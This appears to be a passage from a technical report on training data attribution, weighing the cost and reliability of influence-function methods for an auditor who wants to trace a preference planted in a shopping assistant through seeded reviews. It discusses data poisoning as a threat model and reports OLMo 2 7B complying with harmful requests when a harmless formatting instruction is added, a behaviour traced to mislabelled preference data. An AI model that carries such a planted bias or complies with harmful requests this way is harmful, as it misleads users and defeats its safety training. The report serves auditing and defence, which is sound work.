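| Candidate set | Tokens | Model weights | Operations | H100-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
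|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gigabyte of fine-tuning text | 250 million | 8 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 11 | $34 |
| 10 million sequences | 5.1 billion | 8 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 230 | $690 |
| 10 million sequences | 5.1 billion | 52 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 1,500 | $4,500 |
| C4, a filtered web crawl | 160 billion | 8 billion | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 7,200 | $22,000 |
| Corpus the size of Llama 3 8B's | 15 trillion | 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 670,000 | $2.0 million |

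These figures are lower bounds, because they count only the forward and backward passes. They leave out failed runs and the work of fitting the curvature, reading the data and comparing each document with the queries. Attribution also uses the hardware less efficiently than training, because it needs each document's gradient separately, while training can sum the gradients of a whole batch in one large multiplication. A 52-billion-parameter model needs 104 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it doesn't fit on one H100, and the GPUs that share it spend some of their time exchanging data with each other.

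### Storing gradients for later queries

Query batching has a drawback for an auditor, who rarely knows all her questions at the start. She might ask about kettles, find something odd in the results, and then want to ask about raincoats. If she compressed only the query gradients, she has to scan the documents again.

The alternative is to compress the document gradients and store them. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* for an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on C4. Their method, TrackStar, computes the gradient of each of C4's 365 million passages once and reduces it to 65,536 numbers. To answer a new query, it compresses the query's gradient the same way and compares it with the stored ones.

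The reduction uses random projection. Each of the 65,536 numbers is a weighted sum of gradient entries, and the weights are random but identical for every document and query. The dot product of two of these short lists approximates the dot product of the two full gradients because the random errors mostly cancel. Longer lists give a better approximation.

Chang and colleagues projected each block of the gradient from both sides, which they describe as equivalent to LoGra, a method published by Choe and colleagues in 2024. Yu and colleagues ran LoGra with 16 numbers per side, which reduced the gradient of each thin adapter matrix to a 16 by 16 table. The adapter's 496 matrices then gave 126,976 numbers instead of 130 million. LoGra also takes little compute, because it can shrink a token's layer inputs and output gradients before multiplying them and so never has to write out the full gradient.

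The index for C4 took up 87 terabytes, or roughly a quarter of a megabyte per passage. Uncompressed gradients at two bytes per number would take 16 gigabytes per passage and 5.8 exabytes in total. A storage system that reads 10 gigabytes a second could read the index in about two and a half hours, and one reading can serve many queries. Chang and colleagues used 5,415 factual queries.

Storage also limited the quality of the scores. Chang and colleagues saw little further gain for their models of 154 million and 1 billion parameters as the lists approached 65,536 numbers. Scores for their 8-billion-parameter model were still improving at that length, but they stopped there because of memory limits. An auditor of a larger model might need longer lists.

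An index works for only one set of weights, so if the maker of the shopping assistant releases an updated model, the auditor has to compute every gradient again. TrackStar also divides each gradient entry by a running estimate of its typical size, which the training software keeps during training but developers seldom publish. The auditor would have to approximate this estimate from sample text or do without it. Chang and colleagues got similar results without it as long as they kept their curvature correction, so its absence should matter little.

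*LoRIF* (2026) describes a way to shrink the index further by storing each layer's projected gradient as two thin tables instead of one full one. For a 64-by-64 table, the thinnest version needs 128 numbers instead of 4,096. Even this version kept meaningful attribution quality. For the same storage, projecting to a larger table and compressing it hard worked better than projecting to a smaller table and keeping more detail.

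*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compresses gradients even further. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, it reduces each example's gradient from 162 megabytes at half precision to 96 kilobytes. The researchers retrained the model on random subsets of the data and checked how well each method's scores predicted the outcomes. The new method predicted them better at 96 kilobytes than any rival compression method did at 1,536 kilobytes. At 96 kilobytes per passage, an index of C4 would take 35 terabytes, although a model much larger than GPT-2 may need more per passage.

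All of these methods need a forward and backward pass for each document, so the GPU-hours in the table above still apply. An auditor could shorten the backward pass by computing gradients for only the last layer, as some earlier work did. But Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread about evenly across the layers on average and that the middle layers reflected the more abstract patterns, so a last-layer score would miss much of that.

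A small team no longer has to write its own attribution software, though it still has to pay for the GPUs. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source library that stores gradients on disk and spreads the work across several machines. It includes the first open-source version of TrackStar, along with two other methods, SOURCE and MAGIC. SOURCE isn't much use with a weights-only release, because it needs copies of the model saved during training. A second library for language models, *dattri-LLM*, appeared in September 2026.

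### Measured GPU-hours

Yu and colleagues published the most detailed cost records. They taught their 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so they knew which documents each answer came from, and ran more than a dozen attribution methods on the results. They varied the number of candidate documents from 50 to 5,000 and mostly used 200 queries. The study took 2,426 GPU-hours over 843 jobs, not counting failed attempts. The table shows the largest groups of methods, with times for one fine-tuned model on one A100.

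| Job | 500 documents | 5,000 documents | GPU-hours in the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC and two plain gradient comparisons | about 4.8 hours | 39 hours | 820 |
| Layerwise projected gradients (LoGra, TrackStar and two others) | 1.0 hour | 6.6 hours | 266 |
| TRAK, which projects the whole gradient at once | 0.3 hours | 2.7 hours | 100 |
| Methods that use eight saved checkpoints | about 3 hours each | 22 to 28 hours each | 1,233 |
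| BM25 keyword search, without a GPU | 5 seconds | about 6 seconds | 0.12 |

The EK-FAC job took a third of all the GPU-hours, although it covered only three methods and skipped some of the largest settings. The two plain comparisons in that job use the same document gradients as EK-FAC, so the records do not show how many GPU-hours EK-FAC alone would take. Each job scored the documents under two versions of the training loss, and an auditor who needs only one could save close to half of the scoring time.

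Scoring 2,500 documents under one version of the loss took 556 minutes. The GPU spent 374 of them multiplying each document's gradient, token by token, against the 200 query gradients, which Yu and colleagues had not compressed. Rotating the document gradients into the eigenvector directions took another 76 minutes. The comparison therefore took several times as long as computing the gradients, and the arithmetic above leaves it out. Compressing the queries as Grosse and colleagues did would probably shorten it.

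In one of the smaller recorded settings, the 500 documents contained about 129,000 tokens. The rule of six operations per weight per token gives a floor of about half a minute for computing their gradients on an A100 at 30% of its peak speed. The quickest layerwise projection pass took 9 minutes, roughly 16 times the floor, and EK-FAC scoring took 87 minutes, roughly 160 times the floor. Small jobs on short documents use a GPU inefficiently, and this was research code, so a large scan with tuned software should come much closer to the floor, though it would be unwise to budget for only that much time.

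### What a small team can afford

Almost any team that has a fine-tuning set can afford to score it, so the auditor's obstacle here is the missing data, not the money. Without token-by-token scores, the EK-FAC job took about 6 GPU-hours per 1,000 documents, and the layerwise projection job took about 0.64. Scoring 100,000 short fine-tuning samples would therefore take about 590 GPU-hours with EK-FAC or 64 with layerwise projection, which is $1,800 or $190 at $3 an hour. A million samples would cost ten times as much, which is still under $2,000 with layerwise projection. These rates come from a 4-billion-parameter model and cover only its LoRA adapter. The bill would be higher if the maker of the shopping assistant had fine-tuned all the weights of a larger model.

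A team with some funding can afford to score a slice of a web crawl. Scoring ten million sequences costs at least $690 on an 8-billion-parameter model and $4,500 on a 52-billion-parameter one. If the scan cost 16 times this minimum, as the layerwise projection pass does, the totals would be about $11,000 and $72,000. The auditor would want to collect a few hundred queries before starting, or store projected gradients so that she could run more later. Scoring all 160 billion tokens of C4 would cost at least $22,000 on an 8-billion-parameter model and could cost ten times that. Scoring a substitute corpus of the same size would cost as much as scoring the real one.

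Scoring a whole pretraining corpus is beyond a small team. Even at the minimum compute, a scan the size of Llama 3 8B's training run would occupy more than 900 H100s for a month, and Llama 3 8B is far smaller than the largest open-weight models. The developer could afford the scan, having already paid for a training run of the same size.

If the developer has published the corpus, a small team can still search all of it by keyword and compute gradients only for the best matches. At the EK-FAC rate above, the 10,000 sequences that Grosse and colleagues kept for each query would take about 60 GPU-hours on a small model. This method could work well for finding planted reviews that name the retailer, but it would fail if the planted documents share few words with the auditor's questions.

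## How often a high score points to the documents responsible

Suppose the developer of the shopping assistant publishes all of its training data, and the auditor can pay to score every document. She asks where to buy a kettle, the assistant names the retailer, and an attribution method gives her a ranked list of documents. She needs to know how often the documents at the top of such a list produced the answer.

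How often a high score points to the documents responsible depends on what counts as producing the answer. A document may state the answer, like a review that calls the retailer the best place to buy a kettle. It may only resemble the query, like a forum thread in which someone asks where to buy a kettle and is told about a different shop. Or it may be a document whose removal from the training data would change the answer, whatever its subject. A document can fit all three descriptions or only some of them. In Parikh's study, preference training shifted the models' choice of brand although almost none of the preference pairs named the brand.

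An auditor investigating a planted behaviour wants the documents whose removal from the training data would change it. Researchers rarely have the compute to retrain a model to find them, so many studies instead check whether a method returns documents that state the answer.

### Stating a fact and teaching it

Chang and colleagues measured both properties for their 8-billion-parameter model, using queries about simple facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. For each query, they took the ten passages that a method ranked highest and recorded whether any stated the fact. They then trained the finished model for one step on one of the passages and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The table gives the average rise over the ten passages, in percentage points. The candidate sets were 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and the whole of C4.

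| Method | Wikipedia: fact in top ten | Wikipedia: rise in probability | C4: fact in top ten | C4: rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 77% | 0.41 | 85% | 0.83 |
| Gecko, a text-similarity model | 79% | 0.31 | 83% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 50% | 0.90 | 52% | 2.11 |
| Sentences known to state the fact | (all) | 0.52 | – | – |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but training on the passages TrackStar found had more than twice the effect on the model's answer. Even training on sentences known to state the fact had less effect than training on TrackStar's passages.

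Many of TrackStar's passages were indirectly connected to the answer. The model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model guesses from associations, here between a name and a nationality. Other passages seemed to be noise. For the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit, the top passage was a podcast listing about comics and the film *Happy Gilmore*, though Chang and colleagues saw relatively few cases this irrelevant. If the auditor's list contains documents that never mention the retailer, she can't tell by reading them whether they shaped the preference or are on the list by accident.

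The single training step is a limited test of influence. It measures the effect of adding one passage to the finished model's training, which is close to what a gradient method estimates, so it probably favours TrackStar over keyword search. It also doesn't show what the model would have answered if it had never been trained on the passage.

Accuracy also depends on how many documents are ranked. Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, another gradient method, with 300 wrong candidates per query, as earlier studies had done. It scored 0.401 on a scale where 1 means that the top-ranked passage always states the fact. When they used all 19.6 million sentences, the score fell to 0.001. They blame the drop mainly on how TRAK computes and scales its gradients, but a good result on a few hundred candidates doesn't guarantee one on a whole corpus.

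### A benchmark with invented facts

Nobody can be sure which documents taught a model a real fact. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented facts. For their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about made-up functions that always return the same value, or about arbitrary rules for sorting objects into queues. The test questions used wording that did not occur in those documents, so a method could not succeed by matching the format of the question.

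Yu and colleagues then changed one property of the dataset at a time. They varied the number of differently worded documents stating each fact from 1 to 50. In some datasets, they also added distractors, which are documents in the same format as the test question but about an unrelated function. They measured recall, which is the share of the N documents stating a fact that appear among the method's N highest-ranked documents. With 50 facts and no distractors, a random ranking would score about 0.02.

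On the function task, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 with one document per fact to 0.45 with 50, which means about 22 of its top 50 documents were right. TRAK fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and adding distractors lowered it to almost zero. The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. On the sorting task, no gradient method scored above 0.32. Keyword search did well in every setting, because the invented function names and the attribute words in the sorting rules are distinctive strings that link a question to its sources. Yu and colleagues regard this as a weakness of their benchmark. An auditor could use the same shortcut to find a planted review that names the retailer, but not a planted document that never names it.

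The scores may still be accurate estimates of influence despite the fall in recall. When 50 documents teach the same fact, a low score may be correct for each, as with the near-identical planted reviews, but the auditor wants to find all 50.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the training loss. For a token with probability p, they compared the usual loss, −log p, with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

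gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p/(1 − p)]

Suppose a planted review ends with the retailer's name, and the trained model predicts that name with probability 0.99. Each token's log-odds gradient is multiplied by 1 − p, which is 0.01 for the name, so the most informative token in the review contributes almost nothing to the review's gradient. A filler word with probability 0.3 keeps 70% of its log-odds gradient. Because the score averages over all the tokens, the filler outweighs the name.

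The remedy was to score each token with the log-odds gradient and average only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Yu and colleagues tested this on the plain gradient product, with 50 documents per fact and distractors. Recall was 0.01 with the usual method, 0.30 with the ten best tokens alone, 0.35 with log-odds alone and 1.00 with both. Across six methods, using both raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The best number of tokens was larger on the sorting task, and an auditor with no known answers to check against would have to guess it.

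The log-odds score no longer estimates the effect of one more copy of a document, since training uses the ordinary loss. Yu and colleagues therefore checked it by retraining on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark of real facts. They removed the documents that each method ranked highest, trained again and measured how far the model's accuracy on the facts dropped, averaged over eight training runs. A larger drop means the method chose better. When they removed the most documents, log-odds increased the drop for TRAK from 8% to 40%. Log-odds and choosing the top tokens together increased the drop from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the plain gradient product. Choosing the top tokens made little difference, at most six points in either direction. Curvature still mattered, since unmodified EK-FAC did better than the plain product with both changes.

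### Bayesian influence functions against EK-FAC

Kreer and colleagues changed the curvature instead of the loss. They report that their sampling method, Bayesian influence functions, matches the best classical influence functions at predicting the results of retraining. In side-by-side examples on an image classifier, the method and EK-FAC often chose similar or identical training images. For a photograph of a terrier, for example, both returned other terriers.

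Kreer and colleagues used the method to measure influence between individual tokens in Pythia-2.8B, a language model. The strongest links were between words and their translations ("She" and "elle"), numerals and their spellings, and related words such as "objectives" and "goals". They describe the method as needing less computation than EK-FAC for a few queries or for token-level detail, and EK-FAC as needing less when many queries reuse the same curvature fit.

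The agreement between the methods is only modest evidence that either is right, and retraining is a stronger check. Kreer and colleagues prove that, for well-behaved models, the leading term of their score is the ordinary influence function. Both describe small changes around the finished weights, so an error from considering only small changes would affect both. A method based on resemblance would also return a terrier.

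### A behaviour traced to preference data

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, ran such a check on a behaviour that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B, a fully open model from Ai2, refuses certain harmful requests but sometimes complies when the user adds a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. On 120 prompts of this kind, 7.6% of its responses were harmful. A copy saved just before preference optimisation almost never complied, so the 378,341 preference pairs used in that stage were the likely source of the behaviour.

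Their method uses activations, the numbers a model's layers compute as it reads text, and needs no gradients. For each of 150 prompts, they fed the earlier copy a harmful response and a harmless one, averaged the activations over each response and subtracted one average from the other. The mean of the 150 differences, which they call a probing vector, is a direction that represents the change in behaviour. They then computed the same kind of difference for every preference pair, subtracting the rejected response from the accepted one, and ranked the pairs by how closely the direction of each difference matched the probing vector.

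Goodfire, where Aranguri is based, describes the top five pairs in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. Each pair responds to a request for crude, mocking or sexual content, in some cases about real people. The accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri conclude that the dataset contains mislabelled pairs. The dataset's developers had sampled responses from 20 language models and used another model to grade them.

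To test the ranking, Xiao and Aranguri removed the top pairs and repeated the preference training from the earlier copy. They did the same with pairs chosen by LESS (a gradient method that doesn't use EK-FAC's curvature), by a language model that judged how toxic each response was, and at random. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after retraining.

| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
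|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| LESS (gradients) | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| Language-model judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Probing vector | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs closest to the probing vector reduced harmful responses by 63% without hurting performance on tests of mathematics and instruction following. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78%, but lowered accuracy in mathematics by about four points.

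Which method is best depends on how many pairs the auditor removes. LESS and the judge did better than the probing vector with 3,000 pairs removed, LESS and the probing vector were about level with 12,000, and the probing vector did best with 30,000. Xiao and Aranguri suspect that gradient comparisons become noisy further down the list. Their error ranges cover variation between prompts but not between training runs, and random removal produced anything from 6.7% to 8.2%, so small gaps in the table may be due to chance. They did not test EK-FAC, which is a different method from LESS.

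Removing the 30,000 pairs, 8% of the dataset, left more than a third of the behaviour in place. Xiao and Aranguri got the biggest reduction, 85%, by removing every pair whose accepted response came from one of four source models. They chose these four with a variant of their ranking, because the models' responses appeared too often near the top. A suspicious source may be more useful to an auditor than a list of suspicious documents, but she can find one only if the developer recorded where each response came from.

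### Behaviours that survive removal

Refusal may be an unusually easy behaviour to trace. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, ran similar experiments on seven behaviours of OLMo 3 7B, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question and a liberal lean. They fine-tuned a LoRA adapter on a 1% sample of the model's fine-tuning data, about 25,000 documents, and scored every document with EK-FAC, activation-based methods and a language-model judge. They then removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% and trained again. Except for refusal, this filtering rarely reduced a behaviour more than removing the same number of documents at random.

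One of the behaviours was telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained such wording, but removing the highest-scoring 10% did not make the model say it less. Rosser and Lee also trained the model only on coding problems, and most of the behaviours still appeared. They suggest that either many documents each contribute a little, or the model already had the behaviours before fine-tuning and almost any training in how to act as an assistant brings them out. They lean towards the second explanation for this model. That explanation could also apply to the shopping assistant, because Parikh found that base models already favoured the brands that the finished models later recommended. However, Rosser and Lee's experiment was a small-scale approximation of the real training run, and full-scale fine-tuning might behave differently.

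They also built a dataset in which they knew which documents were harmful, to check that their methods worked at all. It mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice, which make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, with 6,000 ordinary ones. Each method chose 6,000 documents to remove.

| Method | Share of the risky documents removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
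| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a classifier on activations) | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC found more of the risky documents than the activation method did, but removing the documents it chose helped much less. The documents may have differed in how much they mattered, or the training runs may have varied by chance. Either way, counting the risky documents a method finds is a poor substitute for measuring the effect of removing them. The judge did best here because the risky advice is easy for a reader to recognise, but an attacker could use documents that are harder to spot.

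Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, considered whether removal is simply a weak way to use a good ranking. They worked with four open-weight models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, and in their main experiments they studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that most encouraged abstention and the 2.5% that most discouraged it. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and rewrote the responses. After each change, they retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order.

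Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to what the scores predicted. Rewriting them had large effects in the intended direction, larger than those of rewriting random examples. In a follow-up on refusal with the 7-billion-parameter model, the score on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, started at 0.841. Deleting the examples that EK-FAC ranked as most helpful to refusal lowered it to 0.825. Deleting those ranked as most harmful to refusal should have raised it, but also gave 0.825, and deleting random examples gave 0.806. Rewriting the most helpful examples to teach compliance cut the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples.

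The ranking contained information about which training examples were related to the behaviour, which is useful to a developer who wants to change the model. But an auditor wants to know whether the examples, as written, caused the behaviour she observed. The deletion results address that question, and they give her little reason to trust the list. The rewriting results partly reflect the new responses themselves, since rewriting even random examples changed the score a lot.

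### Effects of groups

The 200 near-identical reviews discussed earlier show how far single scores can fall short of a group's effect. Suppose that, after training on n such reviews, the assistant names the retailer with probability n/(n + 10). The formula is invented, but it flattens as n grows, as one would expect when documents repeat each other. With 200 reviews, the probability is 95%. Removing any single review lowers it by about 0.02 percentage points, so the 200 individual effects add up to less than 5 points, while removing all the reviews together lowers it by 95 points.

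Redundancy also makes a retraining test less reliable when it removes too few documents. If EK-FAC found 90 of the 200 reviews, which matches its recall of 0.45 in CATT's hardest function setting without distractors, the remaining 110 would keep the probability at 92%. The auditor might wrongly conclude that the 90 she removed were not responsible. To guard against this, she can remove more documents in steps, checking whether the probability drops, and search for near-copies of the documents she has already found.

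Conversely, training examples that have little effect by themselves can have a strong effect as part of a larger dataset, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. Anyone who inspects documents one at a time, by eye or with a language-model judge, can therefore underestimate what the dataset teaches. The evidence comes mostly from small models fine-tuned on data built for the purpose, and the study did not test pretraining.

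Influence scores avoid part of this problem because the auditor computes them on a model that has trained on everything, but each score still describes the effect of changing one document while the rest stay fixed. The result also affects how she should retrain. If she trains a fresh model on only the suspect documents, the preference could fail to appear even though those documents contributed to it. Retraining on the full dataset without them keeps the rest of the context in place.

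### What the auditor can report

With only a ranked list, the auditor can say which of the documents she scored have the highest estimated effect on this answer if their weight in training changes slightly, and she can describe what they contain. If the top twenty are near-identical reviews of the retailer from one supplier, that is a good reason to investigate the supplier, even if the scores are unreliable. She can't say that the listed documents caused the preference, or that documents further down did not.

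A retraining test gives her stronger evidence. She removes the named documents, retrains from the copy saved before that stage, and measures how often the new model recommends the retailer on prompts not used for the ranking. For comparison, she does the same after removing an equal number of random documents. She repeats both tests several times because two training runs on the same data can differ. She should also check that the retrained model still works. In one of Rosser and Lee's runs, filtering appeared to stop the model from citing ethical frameworks, but the training had failed to turn it into a proper assistant, and it scored like the earlier model on every behaviour.

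If removing the named documents reduces the preference clearly more than removing random ones does, the auditor can say that the named documents, as a group, contributed to it. The size of the drop gives her a rough idea of their share. She can't say that each document mattered, or that someone put them there on purpose. The mislabelled pairs in OLMo 2, for example, caused a harmful behaviour by accident.

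If retraining without the listed documents doesn't reduce the preference, the result is harder to interpret. The list may be wrong, the removed documents may have had duplicates elsewhere in the data, or the preference may have been present before fine-tuning began. Retraining from an earlier stage could distinguish between these possibilities, but for pretraining that means paying to train a new model.

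## What an influence score means for text the model may never have seen

An auditor with a weights-only release can't run a retraining test, because she has no training data to remove documents from. She can still compute influence scores for pages from a public web crawl. Scoring them against her query gives her a ranked list in the same form as one from the real corpus. Some of the pages may have been in the shopping assistant's training data and others not, but the formula works the same way for both.

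An influence score estimates the effect of adding a document to the training set. If the set already contains that document, the score estimates the effect of adding a second copy, and Grosse and colleagues call this difference "inessential". Whether the document was in the training set affects the score only through the curvature, which one document hardly changes.

Influence functions are also described in terms of removing a document. Because the estimate is linear, adding and removing a document have equal and opposite estimated effects. If adding a review would raise the log-probability of the assistant's answer by 0.01, removing it would lower the log-probability by 0.01. But a developer can only remove a review that is in the corpus, so for a page from outside it, only the effect of adding it makes sense. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses influence functions to study how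 models learn grammar. Even for real training sentences, it treats a score as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence, not as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without it.

### Three claims about one page

Suppose a review that calls the retailer the best place to buy a kettle ranks near the top of ten million crawled pages by influence score. The auditor might want to make any of three claims about the review.

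| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | Training on the review would make the assistant name the retailer more often | An influence score, or a short training run on the review |
| Membership | The review was in the corpus | The published corpus, the developer's records or a membership inference test, which checks whether a given document was in the training set |
| Causation | The assistant would favour the retailer less if the review had not been in the corpus | Membership, and a retraining test |

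Scores over a substitute corpus can only estimate whether training on a text would strengthen the behavior being studied. A review that the auditor wrote this morning can get a high score even though the assistant finished training months ago, so a high score doesn't show that the model was trained on the text.

Text the model never saw can outscore text it trained on, because a token's gradient scales with 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose the assistant predicts the retailer's name with probability 0.99 in a planted review that it learned well, and with probability 0.6 in a paraphrase that it never saw. Other things being equal, the name contributes forty times as much to the paraphrase's score, so a high rank is poor evidence that the model trained on a text.

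Finding that a text was in the training data doesn't show that it caused the model's output either. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts that the text supported, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. It got about 660 right. They then removed the sentences they could find that mentioned both halves of any of those 660 facts, along with many that mentioned only one half, and trained a new model. The new model got 261 of the 660 wrong, but it got about 400 right without the sentences that had supported them in the first model's corpus. Some of those sentences may have slipped past the filter, and related text may have been enough for the model to get some answers right.

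### A crawl full of good reviews

Suppose the auditor scores the crawl and finds that fourteen of the top twenty pages are glowing reviews of the retailer. This could happen in at least three ways:

- Customers like the shop and wrote about it, and the assistant learned the preference from their reviews.
- Someone wrote the reviews so that developers would collect them and train on them.
- The developer planted the preference with private fine-tuning data, and the reviews had no part in it. They score high because training on them would change the same weights in the same direction.

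The list could look the same whether or not someone planted the preference. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that someone did. She estimates that good reviews would top the list 80% of the time if the preference was planted and 70% of the time if it wasn't. Finding them there raises her suspicion to 11%, and not finding them there lowers it to 7%. These numbers are invented, but the list will hardly change her view unless the real percentages are much further apart than 80% and 70%, and she has little reason to think they are.

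An empty result doesn't rule out that someone planted text in the training data, partly because the method can miss relevant pages. Grosse and colleagues found that a training sequence had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. When they reversed the order, the influence fell to nearly zero. The auditor's query mentions a kettle and then the retailer, so a review that names the retailer before the kettle might score close to zero even if the developer trained on it. The crawl may also be too small to include the planted text, or that text may never have been public.

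The auditor can make the scores more specific by following Sindlinger and colleagues, who subtracted a document's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. For two of the four grammatical patterns they studied, the subtraction was essential for finding the relevant sentences. The auditor would score each page against the answer that names the retailer and against the same answer with a rival's name in its place, then subtract the second score from the first. General shopping advice would raise both answers by similar amounts, so it would rank lower. The subtraction gives her a better test of the strengthening claim but no new evidence about membership.

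She may still learn something from the pages themselves. If the fourteen reviews share phrases, appeared in the same week and sit on sites with the same owner, she has found a campaign worth investigating. The evidence for the campaign is the dates and ownership, and the scores only helped her find the pages. The campaign may still have been ordinary marketing aimed at human shoppers.

An auditor who publishes a list of the highest-scoring pages may accuse someone who did nothing wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions can lead to unwarranted blame, even though they scored text their models had trained on. In their Wikipedia experiment, 66% of the ten highest-scoring sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two names, and 19% mentioned both. When an auditor scores a substitute corpus instead, the author of a high-ranking page may have had no connection to the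 model.

### Curvature fitted on substitute text

The auditor also has to estimate the curvature from substitute text, and nobody seems to have measured how much this changes the scores. Sindlinger and colleagues fitted the curvature on the training sentences they scored, and Yu and colleagues fitted it on their candidate documents, which were also training documents. Hong and colleagues compared ways of approximating the curvature, not sources of text for computing it. They note that influence scores may tolerate some curvature errors and be very sensitive to others, so the auditor can't assume a substitute is good enough.

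An auditor's scores can be wrong if the substitute text she uses to fit the curvature has a different mix of pages from the training corpus. Suppose only shopping pages produce any gradient along one direction of the weights, and each has a squared gradient of 50 there. If shopping pages make up 8% of the corpus, the curvature along that direction is 4. If they make up only 2% of the substitute text, the auditor estimates it as 1. With damping of 0.25, she divides a shopping page's score along that direction by 1.25 instead of 4.25, which makes it 3.4 times too high. If she fits the curvature on a crawl that is 40% shopping pages, she estimates 20, and the score is about a fifth of the right value.

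Errors like these move shopping pages as a group relative to other pages. The auditor should therefore fit the curvature on a broad sample of web text, even if every page in her candidate set is about shopping. She can also fit it on two different samples and check whether the same pages rank highest. Researchers could measure the effect on a fully open model such as Ai2's OLMo by fitting the curvature on the actual training data and on a substitute, then comparing the rankings.

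### The argument that attribution needs the corpus

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, studied attribution for outsiders who may lack the trained weights, details of the architecture, the ability to query the model, or the computing power to train one. They always assumed full access to the training data. They argue that without it, the task of measuring what individual training examples contributed is no longer well defined, and they point readers who lack the data to membership inference.

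For each missing item, they found a stand-in and tested how well the resulting scores predicted the results of retraining the real model on random subsets of the data. The table gives the rank correlations for TRAK, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

| What the outsider lacks | Stand-in | Correlation with the stand-in | Correlation without the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact size of a GPT-2 model | DistilGPT2, a smaller relative | 0.165 | 0.169 |
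| The architecture of an image classifier | A simpler convolutional network | 0.137 | 0.324 |
| The computing power to fine-tune GPT-2 | GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 0.182 | 0.161 |
| The training data | Not tested | – | – |

A stand-in model with the same general design worked almost as well as the real model, and one with a different design did much worse. Training the stand-in to imitate the real model's outputs made little difference. The auditor of the shopping assistant has the opposite problem. She has the exact model but none of its training data, so these remedies don't help her.

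The GPT-2 result still matters to an auditor because the version that had not yet trained on the dataset gave scores for it at least as good as those from the version that had. Scores can therefore be informative about text that a model has not trained on. This supports the strengthening claim, but it undermines inferring from a good score that the text was in the training data. The models and datasets were small, and the correlations were all low. Zhang and colleagues also note that their measure tests predictions for a type of model and training process, while an auditor wants to explain one particular set of weights.

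Their reason for leaving out missing data can be expanded into an argument that attribution tells an auditor nothing about planted behaviour unless she has the corpus:

1. An attribution method can return only documents from its candidate set.
2. The planted documents are not in any candidate set that an outsider can assemble.
3. The behaviour came from documents.

The first two premises imply that the method can't return the planted documents. The third implies that an auditor who had the corpus could find the source there, so the obstacle is the missing corpus. Each premise is open to an objection.

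### Overlap with the public web

The first premise is true by construction. But developers collect much of their pretraining text from the public web, so a public crawl will probably contain part of the corpus, possibly including some of the planted documents.

Let f be the share of the corpus that the auditor also holds, and suppose someone scattered k planted documents at random through the corpus. The chance that she holds none of them is (1 − f)^k, so the chance that she holds at least one is

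1 − (1 − f)^k

The table uses 250 planted documents. The last column assumes that she notices 45% of the planted documents she holds, a figure borrowed from EK-FAC's recall on one of CATT's invented-function tests. The chance that she notices at least one is then 1 − (1 − 0.45f)^k.

| Share of the corpus held | Planted documents she can expect to hold | Chance of holding at least one | Chance of noticing at least one |
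|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (private data) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 0.025 | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 22% | 11% |
| 1% | 2.5 | 92% | 68% |
| 10% | 25 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With 1% of the corpus, she has a 92% chance of holding at least one planted document, but she can expect only two or three. They would look like any other good review, and she could not tell from their scores that the developer trained on them. Scoring 1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus on an 8-billion-parameter model would also cost at least $20,000 at the prices used earlier. If the planted reviews name the retailer and are still online, she could spend less and collect more of them by gathering only pages that mention the retailer.

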